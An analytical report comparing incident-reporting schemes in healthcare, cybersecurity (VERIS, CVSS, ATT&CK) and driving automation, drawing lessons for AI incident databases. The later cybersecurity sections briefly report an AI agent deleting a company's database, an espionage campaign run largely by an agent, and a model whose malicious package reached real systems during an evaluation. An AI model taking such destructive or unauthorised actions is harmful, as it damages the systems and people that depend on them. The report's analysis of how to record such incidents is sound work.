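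In 2011 WHO began work on a smaller scheme, the Minimal Information Model. It compared incident reports from Belgium, Canada, Denmark and Japan and found that the details varied greatly with each system's purpose and resources, while the broad categories were more consistent. The model has eight categories for countries without a reporting system and ten for those with a working one. Both versions cover the patient's age and sex, the time and place, the type of incident, its outcome, the action that followed and the reporter's role, and both leave room for free text.

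WHO and the EU tested the model on 407 reports, in 25 formats, from ten European countries. Seven of the ten countries complied fully with its categories. This is good evidence that existing forms can supply the information, but it doesn't show whether two people would fill in a category the same way. Most of these countries also had a standardised national system already. In a later evaluation covering four other regions, only four countries took part, and resistance to change was the greatest obstacle.

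The shorter model has a drawback. WHO says the categories for causes still need work, and the European trial found the reporting systems were of very limited use for learning. Similarly, aviation coders agreed more readily on broad levels of cause than on finer ones. A short form can give comparable counts of what happened, but preventing a repeat usually depends on the free text or an investigation.

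Countries can use the model without replacing their systems by mapping their existing data to it, according to WHO's *Minimal Information Model User Guide* (2016). That seems realistic for AI incident databases too. They are unlikely to agree on one full schema, but they could all export the date, the system, the harm and a few other fields. The reporter's role would also be worth including. WHO advises designers to make clear whether information comes only from the person who reported the incident or from a later investigation, since the reporter's account alone may be early, partial or wrong. The source is easy to record and helps readers judge how much to trust the record.

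### England replaces its reporting system

England's health service collected incident reports in the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) from October 2003. The system held about 30 million records by the time it closed, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*. NHS England, which oversees the service, launched a replacement, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), in July 2021 and closed the NRLS in June 2024.

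The old technology was wearing out, and the categories were also a problem. Staff had to choose one incident type from a fixed list. In MEG Support Tools' *Lucie Mussett*, an interview on a software vendor's website, the project's lead said that complicated incidents ended up under "other", where analysts might overlook them, and that technical limits prevented major changes to the list. NHS England's *Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) Service* (2024) adds that the old lists mixed up incidents, outcomes and contributing factors. Suppose a nurse confuses two similar packets and gives a patient the wrong drug, and the patient becomes dizzy and falls. The packaging is a contributing factor, the wrong drug is the incident and the fall is an outcome, but someone who can choose only one category has to leave out the other two.

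| Field | Old system (NRLS) | New system (LFPSE) |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | One type from a fixed list | Several answers, with follow-up questions |
| Harm | One overall grade | Separate physical and psychological grades |
| Patients | A separate record for each patient | Up to ten patients in one record |
| Kind of event | Incidents only | Incidents, risks, poor outcomes and good care |
| Organisation | Assumed to be the one reporting | Separate fields for where it happened and who recorded it |

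One of these changes, the addition of separate "risk" and "outcome" event types, has had little uptake so far. Staff used to report risks as incidents, which meant grading the harm before any had occurred. The "risk" type was meant to fix this, and the "outcome" type was for bad results that might or might not involve a safety incident. But a notice on the recording form, NHS England's *What kind of event do you want to record?*, now suspends the mandatory use of both. The two types made up less than 2 percent of events in January to March 2026, according to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026).

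The published trends were disrupted more. NHS England paused its official statistics after October 2022 and resumed them only in April 2025, with the new data. Its *Data principles* warn that the two datasets are not directly comparable, because the concepts and definitions have changed.

Both systems were running for three years, which was an ideal chance to double-code. Most organisations seem to have kept sending reports to the old system after joining the new one. But NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026) says that there is no direct link between the datasets, and that it isn't yet clear how far organisations reported the same incidents twice. If each incident had carried a shared number, as in European aviation, analysts could have calculated a comparability ratio for every grade of harm. Instead they have monthly averages from before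 and after the transition:

| Physical harm | Old system, January 2021 to September 2023 | New system, July to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3.4% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +29.9% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89.3% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +86.9% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128.0% |

NHS England thinks a real increase in harm on this scale is unlikely, given that reporting is mostly voluntary and the grades are partly subjective. One possible explanation is that organisations used to check the grades before uploading their reports in batches, whereas the new system receives each record immediately. Another is that staff were still learning to use the new system.

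Neither explanation seems sufficient. NHS England extracted the data in January 2026, more than a year after the last of these incidents, so staff had plenty of time to correct hasty grades. The figures have also stayed high, with 4,126 fatal records in January to March 2026, or about 1,375 a month. The wording of the instructions may be partly responsible. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* tells staff to choose "fatal" if the patient has died and the incident "may have contributed", and a separate question asks how much it contributed. The guidance says that the thresholds are meant to be the same as before, but a cautious recorder could easily read this wording as a lower threshold. Having staff grade a few hundred of these records under both the old and new instructions would show whether the wording affects the grades.

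The 3.4 percent rise in "no harm" incidents is also misleading. The new system received about 250,100 incidents a month in the second half of 2024, but the grades in the table add up to about 231,700. The other 18,400 had no grade, mostly because the number of patients was unknown, and NHS England thinks these incidents probably involved no patients. In the old system, practically every record had a grade. If staff would have marked these incidents as "no harm" in the old system, the like-for-like rise is about 16 percent.

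### How well people fill in the fields

In the old system, only 13 of the roughly 7.6 million incidents from 2021 onwards lacked a harm grade, compared with 241,162 of about 3.1 million in the new system. The old data were more complete by the usual measure, but some of the grades were meaningless because there was no patient to harm, as when a medicine fridge was faulty but nobody had taken medicine from it. A blank is more accurate in such cases, and "not applicable" is better still because it can't be confused with a skipped question. AI incident records need the same option to separate incidents where the number of people harmed is unknown from those where there was nobody to harm.

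Another field in the latest figures is almost always filled in but not very informative. Of the 804,069 incidents in January to March 2026, only three lacked an answer about "involved agents", here meaning things such as medicines, devices and IT systems, but most of the answers were "none of the above". NHS England expected this, because the field is mainly used to route records to other bodies and trigger further questions. Basic facts were missing more often, as about 4.9 percent of the incidents had no date of occurrence and 1.5 percent had no code for the organisation.

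There is little evidence on whether staff agree with each other when they grade harm. NHS England gives no kappa for the harm grades in its reports, though it acknowledges that some subjectivity will always remain. To reduce it, the new guidance ties the grades to things that people can observe. For example, harm is moderate if the patient needs less than two weeks of extra hospital care and less than six months of further treatment, and severe beyond either limit. That should help, but someone reporting on the first day still has to predict the recovery. In the guidance, a pressure ulcer that needs three months of extra care counts as moderate harm, but the same ulcer on a heel counts as severe if it is likely to affect the patient's mobility after it heals. Staff can change the grade later. An AI incident record should let people change the blast radius too, since the damage from a deleted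 database may take weeks to emerge.

Grading psychological harm has worked less well. The grades mirror those for physical harm, and staff must fill them in whenever a patient is involved, but NHS England has so little confidence in the answers that it left them out of its figures for early 2026. Separating the two kinds of harm was reasonable, since they may call for different responses. However, data from a mandatory field can go unused for years if people can't fill it in reliably.

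The new system's categories are still changing. In early 2026, 18.3 percent of incidents from NHS trusts and primary care were recorded under version 6 of the taxonomy and the rest under version 5, and 75 organisations were sending both. To chart incidents by type of service, analysts had to merge categories until the versions matched. For example, one version has a single maternity category for inpatient and community care, so they merged the other version's separate categories into it. The chart therefore doesn't show maternity wards and community maternity care separately, even where the original records do.

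## Cybersecurity: breach records, severity scores and attack techniques

NHS England had to merge categories before it could compare two versions of its taxonomy. Verizon, the American telecoms company, has replaced its published categories of security incident more drastically but lost less comparability, because it computes the categories from detailed fields that stay in each record.

Those fields come from VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, which anyone can use for free. Verizon uses it to combine data from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurers, some of which keep records in their own formats. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were breaches, meaning an unauthorised party definitely obtained data.

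### The four parts of a VERIS record

- The actor is whoever caused the incident: someone outside the organisation, someone inside it or a business partner.
- The action is what the actor did. The seven categories are hacking, malware, social (deceiving or pressuring people), misuse of legitimate access, physical acts such as theft, error, and environmental events such as floods.
- The asset is what the action affected, such as a server, a laptop, a paper document or a person.
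- The attribute is what the asset lost: confidentiality, integrity or availability.

Coders can choose several values for each part, and most categories are divided into finer "varieties". VERIS's *Topic Specific Guidance* describes an ordinary breach in which a small company mails documents to the wrong people because of an off-by-one error, as might happen if every letter went to the next person on the address list. One recipient opens the envelope and contacts the company.

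| Part | Coding |
|---|---|
| Actor | Internal, end-user |
| Motive | Not applicable |
| Action | Error: misdelivery, through inadequate processes |
| Asset | Documents |
| Attribute | Confidentiality: 1,337 personal records, disclosure "yes" |

If the employee had wanted the wrong person to have the documents, the action would be misuse instead of error. Coders record a motive for each category of actor, and the options in VERIS's *Actor Variables* (2014) include espionage, financial gain, fear, fun, grudges, ideology and convenience. They use "secondary" for an attack that aids another attack and "not applicable" for unintentional acts.

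When a laptop goes missing, often nobody knows whether it was lost or stolen. Under VERIS guidance, coders record a loss unless they have good reason to suspect theft, because losses are far more common. The rule makes coders more consistent, but it also adds to the count of losses that seems to justify it. Verizon now finds loss roughly four times as likely as theft, and some unknown part of that ratio comes from the rule. If coders for an AI incident database assumed "no attacker" in doubtful cases, they would distort its adversary field in the same way.

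Coders also have to judge whether anyone saw the data, answering "yes", "potentially" or "no". The VERIS guidance is inconsistent about how to code a lost laptop. The explanation is for an encrypted laptop and gives "no", but the sample record below it describes an unencrypted laptop and gives "potentially". The answer matters because an incident counts as a breach only if disclosure is confirmed. In Verizon's 2026 report, 88 of 525 incidents involving lost or stolen assets (17 percent) were breaches, compared with 82 percent a year earlier. Verizon suggests this may be partly because victims couldn't confirm whether anyone had looked at the data. If so, the drop doesn't necessarily mean that data on lost devices is safer.

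### Unknown values and confidence

VERIS separates "unknown" from "other", as the aviation categories do. Verizon leaves unknown values out of its sample sizes and counts "other". Its sample sizes therefore give a rough idea of how often contributors could fill in each field for the 22,624 breaches in the 2026 report:

| Field | Breaches in the sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Category of action | 22,624 | 100% |
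| Category of actor | 22,345 | 98.8% |
| Type of asset | 20,862 | 92.2% |
| Variety of action | 19,550 | 86.4% |
| Motive | 18,175 | 80.3% |
| Variety of asset | 9,723 | 43.0% |

Every recorded incident has a category of action because Verizon rejects those without one. Motive is recorded surprisingly often for a state of mind, probably because 48 percent of the breaches involved ransomware, and a ransom demand leaves little doubt about what the attacker wants. Some incidents may also lack a motive because they were errors. Contributors usually knew the general type of asset a breach had affected, such as a server, but could record the specific kind less than half the time.

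Leaving out the unknown values is safe only if the known cases resemble the rest. Widup (2021), a co-author of Verizon's reports, presented the finding that breaches affected cloud assets more often than on-premises assets. This finding came from 171 breaches, 146 of which involved the cloud. For another 4,684 breaches, nobody had recorded whether the affected assets were in the cloud or on premises.

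share among known cases = 146 / 171 = 85.4 percent

lowest possible share = 146 / 4,855 = 3.0 percent

highest possible share = (146 + 4,684) / 4,855 = 99.5 percent

Widup put the number of unknown cases on the same slide as the finding. AI incident databases should also show the number of unknown cases alongside their findings, especially for fields such as autonomy level that news reports often leave out.

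VERIS handles confidence less well, because each record has only one rating. The schema file *vcdb-merged.json* allows "high", "medium", "low" and "none". *Incident Tracking and Reporting*, a Californian government guide that reproduces the VERIS instructions, describes the rating as the coder's certainty that the information about the incident is accurate. But an investigator may be sure that someone copied a database and only be guessing who did it. If the record is marked "medium", a reader can't tell which part is the guess. The disclosure field works better, because "potentially" applies to one fact. In an agent incident, the failure locus is often much less certain than the damage, so one rating for both would be of little use.

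A separate field marks an incident as confirmed, suspected, a near miss or a false positive. For a near miss, coders can fill in the actor, action and asset and leave the attribute blank, because no asset lost confidentiality, integrity or availability.

Each record also has only one primary victim. Verizon's *This framework ain't big enough for the both of us* explains that if a record had two, nobody could tell which actions and assets belonged to which victim. Researchers therefore create two linked records for an attack that passes from a supplier to a customer. The schema includes a campaign identifier, so analysts can count either victims or campaigns.

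### Regrouping the incident patterns

VERIS records are too detailed for most readers, so in 2014 Verizon began sorting incidents into patterns, which are common combinations of actor, action, asset and attribute. Its simple rules for assigning incidents to patterns fitted less well as attacks changed. Verizon's *Incident Classification Patterns* (2021) describes how the company redid the classification from scratch.

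The dataset had more than 800,000 rows and almost 2,600 columns. Verizon chose 517 of the columns, gave recent incidents more weight and grouped the incidents with spherical k-means. This method starts with a fixed number of cluster centres and assigns each incident to the closest one. It then moves each centre to the middle of its incidents and repeats both steps until the clusters barely change. Verizon also allowed an incident to belong to a second pattern if that pattern was almost as close as the first.

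Verizon's analysts still made important choices. They tried several numbers of clusters, settled on eight for breaches and ten for incidents, then merged some clusters and named the results. They combined five clusters into a new pattern, System Intrusion, which covers complex attacks with many steps. The other new pattern was Social Engineering. Four old patterns disappeared: Crimeware, Cyber-Espionage, Point of Sale and Payment Card Skimmers.

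Verizon moved incidents from the old Cyber-Espionage pattern to whichever pattern matched the way the attack worked, reasoning that a company needs the same defences whether the attacker works for a government or for profit. That makes sense for a company but not for someone who studies espionage, who can still count cases using the motive field in every record. Verizon's 2026 report gives espionage as the motive in 12 percent of System Intrusion breaches.

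Verizon could also apply the new patterns to old records, because these already had the necessary fields. The new patterns covered 99.5 percent of the good-quality breach records from all years, so Verizon could redraw its trend charts using the same patterns throughout. But anyone who had copied figures from earlier editions could not simply extend them with the new ones. Verizon warns that a pattern with the same name may cover different incidents, so an incident in "Miscellaneous Errors" in 2014 might not be there in 2021. As with the FAA's runway-incursion category D, a new name or a version number would have prevented the confusion.

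Recomputing the patterns does not correct for changes in which incidents enter the dataset. System Intrusion rose from 36 percent of breaches in the 2024 edition to 60 percent in the 2026 edition. Part of this may be a real increase, but Verizon has also expanded its bulk collection of data on ransomware gangs and acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented. Almost all ransomware cases fall into this pattern, so the other patterns' shares can shrink even if those breaches have not become less common. Widup pointed out in 2021 that errors had become a smaller share of breaches only because other types had grown faster.

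As with ICD-11's separate lists, an AI incident database could compute its broader groups from observable details, such as which tool the agent used, what its access token allowed and whether a person approved the harmful step. With only about a thousand records, it would probably do better to group incidents by a few written rules than by clustering, since a handful of new incidents could shift a small cluster.

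### When the detailed fields change

This approach depends on the detailed fields staying fairly stable, but these also change. The VERIS project keeps its category lists in a separate file from the schema so that it can update them more often. It also publishes software that converts records from one version to the next. But a change in coding practice can disrupt a data series even when the categories stay the same.

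In its 2026 report, Verizon moved some cases of remote access from the "server" category to "network", which covers devices such as routers and firewalls. The 2025 edition had put network devices at 0.3 percent of breaches. Under the new coding, the 2025 figure rises to 1.5 percent, and the 2026 figure is 5 percent.

increase from recoding = 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 percentage points

increase under the same coding = 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 percentage points

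Verizon also expanded its list of ways that breaches begin to include pretexting, in which an attacker uses an invented story to talk the victim into helping. The share of breaches that began with stolen or abused passwords fell from 22 to 13 percent, but it would have been 16 percent under the old list, so a third of the drop came from the longer list. In both cases, the extra figure lets readers separate the real change from the effect of the new coding.

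The third example has no such figure. Coders used to record mainly that ransomware had made data unreadable, and did not consistently record the interruption to the victim's business. They now record interruptions more fully, and the share of incidents with one has risen significantly. Verizon says that large outages have also become more common, but without a sample coded both ways, readers can't tell how much of the rise came from the outages and how much from the change in coding.

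### Scope in the CVSS severity score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates weaknesses in software from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. The score reflects what an attacker could do with a weakness, whether or not anyone has done it. But version 3 (2015) included a metric called Scope, which resembles a field for blast radius in an incident schema.

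Scope was "unchanged" if the damage stayed within the part of the system that controlled the vulnerable component, and "changed" if it reached something under separate control. For example, scope changed if a flaw in a virtual machine could let an intruder take over the computer that hosts it. Raters had to decide where one system's control ended and another's began, which can be hard in modern software.

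The decision about Scope could affect the score considerably. If anyone with an ordinary account can easily exploit a weakness over a network, with severe effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, the weakness scores 8.8 ("high") in version 3.1 when Scope is unchanged and 9.9 ("critical") when it is changed. When Scope was changed, the rater also scored only the damage to whichever component suffered more, and a reader couldn't tell from the score which component that was.

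*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 196 CVSS users, who rated parts of the score inconsistently even for very common weaknesses. In a follow-up survey of 59 participants, 68 percent gave different severity ratings to the same vulnerabilities they had rated before. Training raters to share one interpretation may not be enough if the same person gives a different answer a few months later. The 68 percent figure covers overall severity ratings, so it doesn't measure how much of the inconsistency came from Scope. However, FIRST named inconsistent scoring between vendors as a problem with Scope when it retired the metric.

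CVSS version 4, published in November 2023, has separate confidentiality, integrity and availability ratings for the vulnerable system and for any later systems the damage reaches. Raters still have to decide where the vulnerable system ends, so they will probably disagree at times. But readers can now see where the rater thought the damage fell, and can reassign it if the boundary seems wrong.

Blast radius for agent incidents could be split the same way, with one set of fields for the organisation that ran the agent and another for everyone else. A single field recording whether the damage spread would lose most of the detail in a case like the PocketOS deletion, which damaged the company's own database and also disrupted the car-rental businesses that depended on it.

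### Versions of MITRE ATT&CK

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. Its "tactics" are an attacker's aims, such as gaining access or stealing data, and its "techniques" are ways of achieving them. By 2020 some techniques were much broader than others. Version 7, released that July, reorganised the main catalogue into 156 techniques and 272 sub-techniques. For instance, three older entries for forms of targeted phishing became sub-techniques of a new technique called "Phishing".

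MITRE published a crosswalk showing what happened to each old technique. If another entry replaces a technique, MITRE marks the old one as revoked and links it to the replacement. If nothing replaces it, MITRE marks it as deprecated. Both kinds stay in the data, much like non-current terms in the medical dictionary MedDRA, but the links from revoked techniques also let software update many old records automatically.

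Even a good crosswalk doesn't preserve every statistic. An attacker who used all three forms of phishing counted as using three techniques before the change and one afterwards, so anyone who tracks the number of techniques per attacker has to recount the older cases.

Changes to the rest of the catalogue cause less trouble. In April 2025, version 17 added coverage of ESXi, a system for running virtual machines. Version 18, in October 2025, reorganised the advice on detecting attacks. This didn't change what earlier attackers had done, so this part of the update gave analysts no reason to recode old incidents.

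Mappings between schemes also need upkeep. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS Methodology* maps VERIS to ATT&CK but leaves out values that don't map cleanly. ATT&CK covers deliberate attacks, so it has no obvious place for an accident such as a misdelivered letter. The Center later had to update the mapping because both schemes had changed, VERIS from version 1.3.5 to 1.3.7 and ATT&CK from 9.0 to 12.1.

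### Attacks without a human attacker

Nearly all the varieties of external actor in VERIS are people or groups, such as activists, competitors, former employees, criminals and governments. The exception is "force majeure", which covers nature and chance. VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014) defines actors more broadly, as "entities" that cause or contribute to an incident, intentionally or not. An AI agent could arguably fit this definition, but VERIS has no category for one.

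This matters little when a person uses an agent to attack someone. The Chinese state-linked campaign that used Claude Code is easy to classify as the work of an external, state-affiliated actor motivated by espionage, but the classification omits how much of the attack the agent carried out.

It is harder to code the July 2026 evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5's malicious package reached real systems. For the owners of those systems, the actor was external, but none of the human varieties describes the model. "Force majeure" would group it with natural events such as weather. "Other" is accurate, but analysts couldn't then separate agents from everything else in that category. Naming Anthropic as the actor would help to show who was responsible but hide what the agent did. The motive is also hard to code, because "not applicable" is for unintentional acts, and coders shouldn't have to decide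 whether a model has intentions.

The action can be ambiguous too. The schema file briefly describes hacking as what a person does at a keyboard and malware as what a program does, so an agent that types commands into someone else's server fits both. The definitions in Verizon's 2026 report work better because they don't depend on who is typing. Hacking is an attempt to get into or harm a system without authority, and malware is malicious software that runs on a device without the owner's informed consent. Under these definitions, an agent's break-in is hacking if it is intentional, and any harmful package it leaves behind is malware.

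Accidents fit more easily. Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024) includes malfunctions under "error", so the PocketOS deletion could be an error that caused a loss of availability. But VERIS doesn't count someone as an actor if their mistake only made an attack possible, such as an employee who misconfigured an application. If coders treated the agent as the actor, the same rule might exclude whoever gave it an overly broad access token, even though tighter permissions might be the best way to prevent a repeat.

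Verizon's 2026 report still sorts actors into external, internal and partner, with no category for AI. In an appendix, the US Secret Service warns about autonomous adversaries but doesn't count any incidents. Verizon's figures on attackers' use of AI come from a separate dataset of 793 people or groups that Anthropic acted against for misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. The median person or group sought help with about 15 ATT&CK techniques. Less than 2.5 percent of the techniques observed were rare, meaning that MITRE listed at most one piece of software that used them. Verizon concludes that AI mainly helps attackers use familiar methods faster and at larger scale.

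That conclusion seems reasonable for most of these attackers, but the measure can't detect a method that ATT&CK doesn't list, as Verizon acknowledges. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) present the wider analysis behind the figures and question whether the number of techniques is a good guide to risk. In the state-linked espionage campaign, the attacker used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, similar to many medium-risk attackers. Yet Anthropic gave the campaign the maximum score of 100 on its risk scale, because the agent did so much with little human involvement. Anthropic notes that ATT&CK doesn't yet list such autonomous operation as a technique. Anthropic designed the scale, so the score isn't independent evidence, but a count of techniques clearly misses what was unusual about the campaign.

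Adding "AI agent" to the list of actors would help with the July evaluation but not with the espionage campaign, where coders would have to choose between the agent and the people directing it or enter both. A better schema would probably keep the actor field for people and organisations, allow "no human attacker" as an answer, and record the agent's autonomy separately. Aviation dealt with drones similarly, by recording the type of aircraft in a separate field. Verizon could then include autonomy the next time it recomputes its patterns, at least for newer incidents.

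## Driving automation: crash reports filed by level of automation

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes and has sorted the reports by the type of driving system involved. The types come from J3016, a standard that the engineering body SAE International first issued in 2014. The NHTSA data are one of the longest official tests of a field for autonomy in incident reports.

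### The six levels

The current version, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Drives, with help |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Stays fully engaged throughout |
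| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in some conditions | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions | Nothing |

The most important distinction is between Level 2, where a person drives with assistance, and Levels 3 to 5, where the system does all the driving when it is on. NHTSA calls Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving systems" (ADS).

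A system's level depends on what it is designed to do and is little guide to how well it does it. A Level 2 car that crosses a city without its driver touching the wheel is still Level 2. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a prototype counts as an ADS if the finished product is meant to be one, even with a safety driver on board.

The April 2021 revision of J3016 replaced a 2018 version and kept all six levels, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems* (2021). It mostly changed the wording. Autovista24's *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation* (2021) explains that the revision named Levels 1 and 2 "driver-support systems" and kept "automated driving" for Levels 3 to 5. SAE International's *Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’* adds that the revision clarified the difference between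 Levels 3 and 4 and defined terms for remote support, in which someone outside the car helps it.

Revisions like this do little damage to a data series, because the levels keep their numbers and roughly their meanings. Another may be coming, since the international edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is listed as due for revision. NHTSA's definitions cite the April 2021 text by date, so a new edition wouldn't change the meaning of the field unless NHTSA chose to adopt it.

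### What companies have to report

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in June 2021 and served it on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers firms that make vehicles or driving systems and firms that operate automated fleets, but not individual drivers. The crash reports are mandatory, unlike the reports that pilots send to NASA, and a company that fails to file them can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

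A crash is reportable if it was serious enough and the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. This window keeps a crash in the data even if the system handed back control a second before impact. But the driver may have been in control for up to 30 seconds by then, long enough for a car at 65 miles an hour to travel more than half a mile. Since 2023, "engaged" has also included failed attempts to switch the system on. A system recorded as engaged was therefore recently involved, but may not have been driving.

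Each report includes the company, the vehicle, the type of system, whether it was engaged, the kind of driver or operator, the car's movement before the crash, the damage, the worst injury alleged and a free-text narrative. The raw files from 2021 to July 2024 had 137 columns, according to *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns* (2025), and NHTSA has since shortened the form. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three answers confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative.

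The form records confidence better than VERIS does, because an engagement status such as "Verified Engaged" applies to one fact instead of the whole record. It also has a field for the source of the information. Companies must report crashes before they have verified the details, but they don't have to investigate further. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates that 9 percent of Level 2 reports and 4 percent of five-day ADS reports will need an update. The low estimates could mean that first reports are usually complete, or that companies rarely learn more after filing them.

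### Three amendments and a planned regulation

| In force from | Serious crashes | Minor ADS crashes | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Report within one day, update on day ten | All, monthly | |
| August 2021 | No change | No change | A web form replaces the PDF |
| May 2023 | Five days if the only trigger is a tow-away or an air bag, otherwise one day | All, monthly | Failed attempts to engage the system count |
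| June 2025 | Five days for all | Monthly, but only some of them | Usually one company reports each crash |

The 2023 amendment mainly affected deadlines. NHTSA (2021) had already decided to allow five days to report crashes involving a tow-away or air bag deployment, because the one-day rule was a burden. The wider definition of "engaged" could add some crashes to the data, but the new deadlines affected only the timing of reports.

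Under the 2025 amendment, a tow-away alone no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable. The amendment also narrowed the reporting of crashes that involve a cyclist who isn't hit. For example, if a cyclist swerved and caused two cars to collide, but neither car touched the bicycle, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) required the maker of a Level 2 car in that collision to report it. The maker now has to report it only if someone dies or goes to hospital or an air bag deploys.

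NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of many minor ADS crashes. When damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000 and there is no serious consequence, a company must report the crash only if its car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. For example, if a robotaxi is stopped at a red light and the car behind it leaves a small dent, the crash no longer appears in the data.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that reports of minor bumps rarely help the agency's investigations. The agency accepts that a stationary automated car can contribute to a crash, but expects to hear about the severe cases. This is a reasonable way to save investigators' time, but NHTSA would now receive fewer reports of small rear-end bumps, and a run of those might be the first sign that a car brakes oddly.

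In the same notice, from May 2026, NHTSA kept the order unchanged after public comments. It declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also plans a regulation to make the order's requirements permanent.

### How thresholds distort the counts

The raw files from 2021 to July 2024 contained 2,703 rows for Level 2 and ADS combined, or roughly 880 a year. NHTSA now expects about 9,130 initial reports a year, about ten times as many, even though the 2025 thresholds are narrower. Larger fleets presumably explain some of the increase, and NHTSA says its Level 2 estimate is high. The narrower thresholds must have removed some crashes, but the growth makes it hard to tell how many. The FAA could separate the effect of its new definition from other changes in runway incursion counts because it had counts under both definitions.

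An analyst could apply some of the new rules to the old reports, for example by removing Level 2 crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed away. But the new data can't be made to match the old rules, because companies no longer file some of the reports those rules required.

Reporting thresholds also differ between levels. NHTSA expects 5,425 initial ADS reports a year, made up of 2,810 five-day reports and 2,615 monthly reports of less serious crashes. It expects 3,704 for Level 2, which has no monthly category.

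all ADS reports / Level 2 reports = 5,425 / 3,704 = 1.46

five-day ADS reports / Level 2 reports = 2,810 / 3,704 = 0.76

ADS has 46 percent more reports than Level 2 if monthly reports are included and 24 percent fewer if they aren't. Even the second comparison is uneven, because a tow-away alone triggers a five-day report for ADS but not for Level 2. NHTSA has good reason to watch ADS more closely, but an AI regulator that required extra reports about highly autonomous agents would likewise make those agents look more dangerous.

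According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2, and the agency is working with them to correct this. These companies were classifying their own products using a published standard, so outsiders working from news reports will probably make more mistakes. NHTSA also used to sort crashes in its charts by the system a car was equipped with. It now sorts them by the system that was engaged and leaves out cases where the type engaged is unknown.

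Documentation can also lag behind a revision. In an earlier version of NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, with data to August 2025, the files followed the new order, but the published field definitions still followed the old one. NHTSA has since updated the definitions.

### Why raw counts can't rank companies

A company whose cars automatically transmit crash data will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. This affects Level 2 most, because most of those cars are privately owned and some companies receive little data from them. NHTSA warns that a company may report more crashes simply because it has better data. Ranking companies by number of reports could therefore penalise those that monitor their cars most closely.

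Duplicates are another problem, because one crash can produce an initial report, several updates and reports from other companies. NHTSA gives matching reports a shared incident number, but the match can fail if a detail such as the vehicle identification number is missing or wrong. Since June 2025, usually only one company has had to report each crash. This should reduce duplicates, but it also makes raw totals from before and after that date harder to compare.

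The largest gap in the reports is mileage, because companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the reports are useful for spotting incidents but can't be used to compare safety without a measure of exposure. NHTSA likewise describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that it did not design for normalised comparisons.

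*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates the missing mileage for one company, Waymo, from published figures. The study took Waymo's "Verified Engaged" reports from San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin and kept only the latest version for each incident. Waymo had announced 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. The study used these figures to estimate the mileage for the period its crash data covered, and divided it among the cities by their shares of Waymo's total to date. The result was about 116 million miles.

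Because that figure is uncertain, the study also tried totals from 100 to 130 million miles, which gave 6.3 to 4.8 reports per million miles. Those rates imply about 630 reports, so the central estimate would be roughly 5.4 per million miles.

The rates for individual cities are less certain. A city's share of all miles to date may differ from its share in a shorter period, particularly in Austin, which has only 7.3 million of the estimated miles. The mileage excludes cars with a test driver on board but the filter doesn't, so the rate is too high if the reports include many such cars.

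Still, this is much better than a raw count, which would make Waymo look nearly 30 times as dangerous as Tesla because of the difference in fleet size. Tesla had filed 22 separate ADS incident reports by July 2026, compared with Waymo's 630, but Tesla's robotaxi service had started a year earlier with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

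The rate also doesn't show how often Waymo's system was at fault. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September 2026 report that another car hit a Waymo from behind at a red light in Atlanta. The Level 4 system was engaged, and a passenger alleged a moderate injury. The crash belongs in the data, but it is weak evidence of how well the system drives.

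### Who was driving?

NHTSA's data counts some crashes as ADS incidents even though a person was driving. In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin wouldn't move forward, and the safety monitor in the car asked for help. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour.

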